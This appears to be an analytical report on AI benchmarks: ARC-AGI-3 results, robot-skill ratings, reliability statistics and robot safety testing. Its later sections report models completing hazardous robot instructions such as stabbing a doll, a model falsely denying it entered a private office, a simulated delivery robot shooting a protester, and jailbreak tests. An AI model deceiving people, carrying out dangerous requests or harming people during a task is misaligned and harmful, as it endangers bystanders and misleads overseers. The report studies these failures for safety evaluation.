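| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress older parts of the exchange.

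The figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings. The scores are 62.7% and 98.6% at the maximum setting, and 54.8% and 99.9% at the high setting. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9%.

The adapter result is better evidence of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games. The adapter gives no hints about the games, so the model must have worked out the rules and goals of nearly all of them itself. Most of the points it lost in the standard harness were therefore probably lost between turns, because it failed to write down something it had already understood. The adapter also allows a fairer comparison with people, who kept their memory from one move to the next.

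The lower result is better for comparing companies' models because they all get the same minimal interface. It also partly measures a useful skill, deciding what to write down. With the minimal interface, more reasoning mostly helped, although the model did better with none than with a little. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter.

Astra also needed less experience than people did, and this finding bears most directly on Chollet's definition. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally uses about as many actions as a person. It had expected a gap in action efficiency between people and machines to remain even after machines could solve the games.

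The model's notes give some idea of how it did this. Astra made up a shorthand for each game to record where things were, which square controlled which mechanism, and a sequence of changes to make. ARC Prize also ran it in PRO-LONG, the harness that has a searchable log and lets the model write code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, one to predict patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. This is much closer to building and testing a theory of the game than to trying keys until something works.

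The benchmark measures efficiency in actions and ignores cost. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. The measure also ignores the model's experience before the test. Chollet's definition accounts for it, but nobody can measure how much of Astra's training was relevant to a new puzzle game, so the benchmark relies on the games being new.

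### Are puzzle games too simple?

OpenAI said at the launch that Astra probably marks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much like Legg and Hutter's definition, this one concerns the range of things a system succeeds at. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra now learns more efficiently than people on ARC Prize's own test, but ARC Prize declines to call it AGI because the test's games are deterministic, have fixed goals and represent little of the complexity of the real world.

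The ARC result doesn't necessarily extend to open-ended work, where the same action may not have the same effect twice, nobody tells the agent that it has completed a level, and the first difficulty may be deciding which problem is worth solving. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts the ARC result with an experiment in which AI agents each had six days and $3,000 to do research on their own. The agents read the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected the papers.

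That experiment came out before Astra, however, so it provides little evidence about this model. OpenAI reports that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematics has fixed rules for checking an answer, but nobody designed those problems to be solvable in 20 minutes.

Minecraft is a better place to look for the limit, because the same model did badly in LiveCraft even with the game paused. It had trouble seeing and moving in a three-dimensional world, and it gave up early. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test either weakness much, and its flat grid is small enough to write out in full as numbers.

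The ARC result supports the claim that Astra learns small, rule-bound systems that it can see clearly, without being told the goal, and from fewer actions than people need. In March no general model could do that at all. The claim is substantial, but it is narrower than saying that Astra is as intelligent as a person.

### Do robot scores measure something separate?

If one general ability lay behind all these results, robot scores should rise and fall with scores on other tasks. Playground, which offers robot evaluations to model developers, examined this in November 2026 with its Robot Intelligence Index. The index turns results from many robot benchmarks into a single rating for each system. A difference in rating corresponds to the odds that one system outscores another on the same benchmark:

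odds = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

Two agents with equal ratings have even odds of outscoring each other. A lead of 400 points gives the higher-rated agent odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives it 100 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051, and π0, a trained policy that led the index in October 2024, has about 1250, so the odds that Astra outscores π0 are roughly 100 to 1. Ratings only measure how agents compare with each other. On the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo-RC, one of the benchmarks in the index, even the top language model finishes only about one in ten.

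Playground ranked 21 language models by their average standing on 13 coding benchmarks and again by their robot rating. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Robot scores may mostly reflect coding skill, since these models control robots by writing code, but the correlation can't show that coding skill is the cause, because it could also arise if newer models are better at everything. The figure is also approximate, because there are only 21 models, many of them from the same few companies.

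Some models have much higher robot ratings than their coding scores predict. Playground drew a trend line through the 13 models released before October and used it to predict the robot ratings of later ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above the line, which gives it odds of about 9 to 1 of beating a model with equal coding scores and a typical robot rating. Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above, or about 3 to 1. The gaps barely changed, to 362 and 186 points, when the prediction also used the models' general intelligence scores from Artificial Analysis.

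Fable's lead is not especially striking, because the older models were typically 90 to 160 points from the trend on individual coding benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead is well outside that range. The coding scale could explain part of it, since the scale uses percentiles, which can't go above 100 however far ahead a model is. But Gemini 4 Carbon has nearly the same coding percentile as Astra (84 against 86) and lies close to the trend, so something other than coding percentile sets Astra apart.

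Playground believes that the cause is robot-specific training, but says that public results can't settle this. OpenAI had the means to do such training. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, describes a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people collected robot data in three shifts. Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team in mid-November and moved the researchers to other teams. GPT-6.2 Astra came out four days later, too soon for the reorganisation to have made the difference. The data could have gone into the model earlier, but there is no public evidence that it did.

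Better spatial ability is another possible explanation. Williams notes that people tried GPT-6 Astra on robots because OpenAI had shown it building three-dimensional models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. A model that can place the parts of a transmission correctly on a computer may well be able to work out where a gripper should go. This explains why the first Astra was good with robots, but the later one rates 317 points higher still, so its spatial ability would need to have jumped again in about two months. Gemini 4 Carbon also fits this explanation poorly, because it matches people at drawing floor plans from photographs, yet its robot rating is ordinary for its coding skill.

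The gap might instead come from the mix of benchmarks. A new model has results on only some of the tests in an index, and a few favourable ones can raise its rating. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, is 237 points above the trend because of a single robot benchmark. But the mix can't fully explain Astra's gap. On Ember-0, the two-armed robot test, the newer model's average roughly doubled over the same 16 tasks, which 量子位 reports are weighted equally. The improvement is real, although the figure of 382 points is uncertain.

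Robot-specific training seems the most likely main cause, because the jump appears in some companies' models but not in others with similar general skills. A better test would use robots and tasks unlike those in any public benchmark. Specialised training should help less there, whereas better spatial ability should help just as much and should also improve results in Minecraft. Playground has a commercial interest in the conclusion that robot skill needs its own evaluation, so an independent repeat of the calculation would be useful.

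If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on robot data, the model is still more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's standard, because it succeeds in more environments than before. By Chollet's standard, a large part of the gain would be skill that came from the training data rather than greater intelligence.

### Familiar tasks, helpful software and few human players

Familiarity with the benchmark is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because companies rarely publish their training data. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 present each puzzle as a grid of numbers, and the official display gives every number a colour. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. The evidence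 is convincing, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained from this material.

The upper limit is easier to measure. ARC Prize released a program that replays recorded human moves, and it scores 100% on all 25 public games without learning anything, so the official leaderboard uses only private games. This prevents replay, but a lab could still generate thousands of similar games and train on them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, deliberately or not. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ more from the public ones, which makes such training less useful, but an outsider can't tell whether Astra was trained this way.

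A benchmark can reasonably include tasks that are familiar to the agent. A household robot should know how to open a refrigerator, and it doesn't matter to the owner where it learned this. But a high score on familiar tasks doesn't prove that the agent could learn to use an appliance it has never encountered.

Aids in the harness can raise a score just as much, as they do in video games. ARC Prize asked outside researchers to build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and let them work with three of the public games. One harness, from Duke University, then took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87, which was not one of the three. On another game, BP35, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. This suggests that the harness happened to suit TR87, rather than that the model was already a good player and needed only a better interface. The Provider Adapter helped more broadly,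 bringing Astra close to a full score across 55 private games.

The human baseline rests on less data than the claim "humans can solve 100%" suggests. The claim means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and its table adds up to 145 complete solutions, or 42%. Two of the games had only two solvers each, out of 14 and 12 players, so the "median human" on the last level of those games is the slower of the two.

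Each level's baseline includes only players who finish the level, so it describes the more successful players. Some of the others may simply have lost interest. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop, and success earned them only $5.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median after finding that one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. When it switched, it also raised the cap for each level from 100% to 115%. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, which is small compared with human scores but large compared with those of the March 2026 models, which all scored 0.5% or less.

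The choice of baseline makes little difference to the overall conclusion about Astra. Astra used about half as many actions as the median player, so the baseline would have to be wrong by a factor of two, on average, to reverse the result. A baseline drawn from fewer people, such as SmartPlay's three expert players, leaves no such margin for error when a model scores close to people.

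## From benchmark success to dependable use

People can use an agent in a kitchen or a factory whether or not it counts as intelligent, as long as they can depend on it. An agent is dependable if it keeps succeeding as conditions change, works at an acceptable speed and cost, and fails only in ways people can tolerate. Most benchmark scores measure only how often an agent succeeds, usually over a small number of attempts.

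### How many trials a reliability claim needs

A robot that succeeds in 95% of attempts will succeed 20 times in a row only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it handles 20 dishes every evening, it will make at least one mistake on nearly two evenings in three.

Showing that a robot is much better than this takes a lot of testing. Suppose it completes n independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

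f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is slightly too high for small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Test | Trials per task for each model | Failure rate that a perfect result still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench | 5 | 45% |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | 10 | 26% |
| Ember-0 | 30 | 10% |
| MP5's scene recognition | 50 | 6% |
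| Enough to show 99% success | 300 | 1% |
| Enough to show 99.9% success | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The benchmarks in the table are designed to compare models. A few dozen trials are often enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but far too few to show that a robot can work without supervision. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all ten navigation episodes in AA-Robotics-Sim, but that result alone is compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

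Results that include failures are also less precise than they look. Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which would be consistent with a true success rate between 51% and 70% if the episodes were independent. That range is only a rough guide because all episodes of the same task depend on one practice session.

Larger tests on real hardware are expensive and slow. Running 3,000 trials of a single task would cost $15,000 at the $5 per episode that Toropov paid. The trials would take 68 days of continuous running at the 32.5 minutes that GPT-6 Astra averaged in its RoboColiseum trials.

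The formula applies only to conditions like those in the test, so even 3,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence of reliability elsewhere if they all take place in the same room with the same objects.

### From the simulator to a real room

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, has 120 tasks. The leading entry, a language-model agent called AMP1, ran 25 episodes of each task and succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 (86.0%). The trained policy π0.5 ran 10 episodes of each and succeeded in 336 of 1,200 (28.0%). These averages are accurate to within about three percentage points, but results for any single task are less precise.

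NVIDIA reports that policies rank in much the same order in RoboLab as in RoboArena, which uses real robots. In RoboArena, volunteers compare policies in pairs, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that a tournament limits the number of expensive real-world runs, and that taking requests from many people makes it harder to tune a policy to the test.

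The agreement between the two rankings helps a developer choose between policies, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often the chosen policy will work. If every policy succeeded half as often on real robots as in simulation, AMP1 would drop to 43% and π0.5 to 14%, and the order would stay the same. RoboColiseum's comparison of simulated and real scores has the same limitation, and it can include only policies that have results in both tests.

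RoboArena's ratings may have their own errors. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned evaluations unfinished. Finishing only some comparisons can skew the ratings, even if the evaluator doesn't intend it.

Robocurve warns in its company profile at the startup investor Y Combinator that models can show large performance gaps in the real world. The company builds real-world tests, so it has an interest in making this argument, but it is probably right that simulation can't replace such tests.

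Real conditions also vary from room to room and from day to day. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), gives several examples. A Google DeepMind robot that handled shoelaces succeeded 70% of the time in an easy version of the task and 40% in a messy one, even though it had more demonstrations to learn from in the messy version. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success and harder items, such as jeans, with 75%. Camera problems can reduce performance more, as they did for GPT-6.1 Sol in RoboColiseum.

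Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it did nearly as well as a model trained on data from those new homes. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Rivière and Denain suspect that familiar things in unusual states, such as a dishwasher that is almost full or a plate with dried food on it, may be harder for robots than new homes. They found no tests of such cases.

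Even a modest share of unfamiliar jobs can substantially raise a robot's failure rate. If a robot succeeds in 95% of familiar jobs and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and one job in five is unfamiliar, its overall success rate is 88%. Its failure rate is then 12%, more than twice the 5% expected from a test on familiar jobs alone.

### Which jobs robots already do

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks in February 2026, using demonstrations, company reports and interviews. They counted only robots that act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat scripted movements or have a person operating them.

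| Stage | Tasks | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | Robots have shown only fragments, such as holding a plank while a person drives the screws |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | Robots do parts of the task, or do it slowly and unreliably |
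| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | Robots have most of the skills, with reasonable reliability |
| Pilot | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food | Robots serve real users in a few places |
| Production | Picking items in a warehouse, navigating underwater | Companies use the robots commercially |

Robots do best where small errors are harmless or where a company can arrange the surroundings to suit them. An error of 10 cm doesn't matter when a robot is crossing a room, but it does when the robot is reaching for a glass. Warehouse robots have to grip thousands of different objects, but they work in a fixed place and their task is simple.

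The survey came out before GPT-6 Astra, so some of its ratings may already be too low, but they are still more useful than a single average. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites the 88% figure from Stanford's AI Index. That figure describes neither folding a T-shirt, which robots do well, nor cooking a full recipe, which no general-purpose robot in the survey had attempted.

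Data from robots at work is scarce. The best comes from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run, with 99.4% success and no human help. At a commercial laundry, its robot folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The roughly 2,000 rejected towels, about 22 a day, are tolerable because a person can easily refold them. No robot benchmark discussed here has a comparable number of trials, but DYNA's robot folded only simple items that are nearly all alike.

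Loki Robotics reports that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in company buildings for more than six months. People had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations. Without a count of these interventions, it is hard to tell how well the robots worked on their own, because a robot could complete its shifts even if it needed help every hour.

For warehouse picking, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability is over 99% and possibly 99.9%. At 10,000 picks a day, a robot would fail 100 times at 99% reliability and 10 times at 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm that picks and stows items, calls for a person when it can't handle something, so its failures usually cause delays rather than loss of goods.

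The survey has even less evidence for underwater robots. No official reliability figures exist, so Rivière and Denain infer reliability "well above 99%" from several years of commercial use. But continued use is only indirect evidence of reliability, because a customer might accept frequent failures if the alternative is sending a diver.

Interventions matter partly because most benchmarks start each episode from a fresh scene. In real use, a dropped part stays on the floor, and the robot has to pick it up, work around it or wait for help. A score based on separate episodes doesn't measure how well the robot handles this.

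### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

The best-known recent factory trial uses Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced in November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the trial on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

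The robot succeeded 96% of the time without a person controlling it. Google called the trial a proof of concept and, according to 凤凰网, did not disclose how long the tasks took, how many trials there were or how fast the line moved.

The precision of the 96% figure depends heavily on the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

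A success rate also depends on what counts as one success. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and errors are independent. If 96% is the rate per bracket, only about 66% of containers would be entirely correct. If 96% is the rate per container, the robot gets about 99.6% of brackets right, which would be close to the warehouse robots' rate.

How much the other 4% matters depends on what goes wrong. A robot that drops a bracket and notices can pick up another, but if it puts the wrong bracket in the right place, that bracket may hold up the line or end up in a car. Suppose the robot handles 1,000 brackets per shift and a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure. At a 96% success rate, the worker spends 80 minutes per shift on repairs, and at 99.9%, two minutes.

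The trial is still better evidence of practical use than a simulated score, because the robot worked on real production lines with real parts. But the result may not extend to other jobs, since sorting brackets is evidently one that suits the model. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists the model's success rates in the laboratory: 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table and 52% for sweeping litter into a dustpan.

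### When a slow robot is worth having

Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle than reliability in new settings. Robots are usually much slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. Compared with a person's eight-hour shift, those longer hours make up for a robot being only 2.5 times slower. A robot 3 times slower than a person does 6.7 hours' worth of human work a day, and one 10 times slower does two. DYNA's napkin folder works at about 60% of human speed, so it would do 12 hours' worth.

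Speed matters less at home, where a slow robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. Cooking is an exception because the food keeps heating while the robot decides what to do.

The survey estimates that a $20,000 household robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner who charges $175 per visit. The estimate holds only if the robot replaces every visit and the owner spends nothing on repairs or on fixing its mistakes. A general language model can also be expensive to run. If moving a few objects costs $5, as it did for Toropov, a daily round of tidying soon costs more than the cleaner.

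### Refusing, failing and being stopped

A robot can do serious damage by successfully carrying out a dangerous request. In September 2026, Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of whether models refuse such requests when they control real robot arms. According to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a VLA from the research institute Ai2, each received five hazardous instructions 20 times. One involved stabbing a doll, and the others involved heat and pressure, electrical equipment, a battery and household chemicals.

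| System | Refused for safety | Completed the task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

The three systems gave 22 safety refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of these were Fable's refusals to stab the doll. Fable refused that request every time but never refused the other four for safety reasons. The 97% in the title of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, is Astra's rate, while Fable attempted the task in 80% of its trials.

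MolmoAct2 is not the safest system, even though it completed the fewest hazardous tasks. It cannot refuse in words, and it often failed because it couldn't do what the instruction asked. Protection that comes from inability disappears as a robot improves, but a refusal can still protect people. Astra completed 60 of the 97 hazardous tasks it attempted. If better arm control raised its completion rate to 95%, it would complete 92 of them without any change in its judgement.

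RoboHarm is a small test that used only one wording for each instruction, so the 20 repetitions show how consistently a model responds to that wording, not how it responds to danger in general. Several instructions did not name the hazard, so the model had to recognise it from the scene. The records are also not fully clear about whether every appliance had power or what every container held. A model that agrees to stab a doll might still refuse to hurt a person. The results are good evidence that these models often fail to recognise or act on a visible hazard, but they can't be used to estimate how often injuries would occur.

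Two other projects also found unsafe behavior when models controlled robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested their five Claude models in everyday situations, both in control of the simulated robot and in text. The models were nearly always safe in text and much less so when they controlled the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The contrast with text is more important than the rates because it means that safe behavior in text is poor evidence of safety in a robot.

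In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) simulated an armed delivery robot whose only task was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs, though this case is harder to judge because the worker's life may have been in danger. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. If these three models also had 30 runs per scene, each could still have a true shooting rate of up to about 10% in any one scene.

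Google DeepMind tests robot models against disguised requests with a set of prompts called ASIMOV-Jailbreak (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. But as 凤凰网 points out, the higher score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms. The set contains hundreds of prompts, so Argon's result leaves only a handful of failures to learn from.

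For these reasons, Popular AI argues for building safety limits into the machine itself, below the model. The motor controller can cap speed and force, or keep the arm out of an area where people stand. An interlock can cut power to a tool when a guard is open. An emergency stop lets a person halt the robot regardless of the model's output. These limits work whether the model has misread the scene, followed a malicious request or made a mistake. Amazon already uses a simple version by keeping people out of Vulcan's work zone. In Butter-Bench, a sensor that stopped the wheels at the edge of a step would have kept the robot from driving down the stairs.

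Such limits work best against crashes and crushing, but they do little when the object itself is dangerous, since a robot can pour the wrong chemical as slowly and gently as water. Preventing that requires restricting what the robot can reach, or having a person approve its use of certain tools and substances beforehand. Approval takes time, so a household might soon turn off the requirement.

Lindahl (2025) reports that researchers who studied harmful commands to robots called for independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine. A certifier, like a buyer, would need about 300,000 tasks without an injury to show with 95% confidence that a robot causes an injury in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Certification would therefore have to rely on the robot's design as well as on trials.

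### Will rapid progress close the gaps?

There is good evidence that robots are improving fast, and people often argue from this that today's failures will soon be irrelevant. The roboticist Benjie Holson set household challenges that Physical Intelligence mostly completed within months. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers, having thought that inserting a key would require a sense of force. In *Project Fetch*, Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had been less than a year earlier, although the people were not robotics experts (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success at closing the toolbox from 0% to 93%.

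However, first successes usually come well before reliable performance. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded on average only about 52% of the time on Holson's challenges. Ilie and colleagues state that language models are far from solving robotics.

Success rates can also make progress towards dependable use look faster than it is. When average success on Ember-0 doubled in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, failures fell from 80.4% to 58.8%, a reduction of about 27%. If failures kept falling by 27% every two months, average success would reach 99% after a little more than two years and 99.9% after nearly three and a half. Two data points can't support a forecast, and the toolbox result shows that progress on one task can be much faster, but the last few percentage points of average success may take longer to gain than the first fifty.

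Training a robot for one job may be a quicker route to dependable use. *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation* describes ENPIRE, an NVIDIA system in which a coding agent resets the scene, runs trials on a real robot, reads research papers and rewrites the training code, with no person involved. ENPIRE reached about 99% on four tasks involving close physical contact. NVIDIA reports results from only one set-up, so it is unknown whether the robots would do as well elsewhere. If the method does work elsewhere, a factory could let an agent train its robot on site, and the robot would need to be dependable only there.

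Rapid progress also makes reliability harder to demonstrate. A record of 3,000 trials without a failure is evidence about only the model and harness tested. A new model may be better on average and still fail at something its predecessor did well. A company that changes models every two months must either repeat much of the testing or rely on evidence about a system it no longer uses.

Greater skill alone will not make robots safer, because it also helps them complete dangerous requests. Judgement seems to be improving too, since the three models that never fired the gun are all recent, but developers have to work on judgement separately and test it in models that are controlling a robot. Limits in the motor controller have the practical advantage of staying in place when the company installs the next model.
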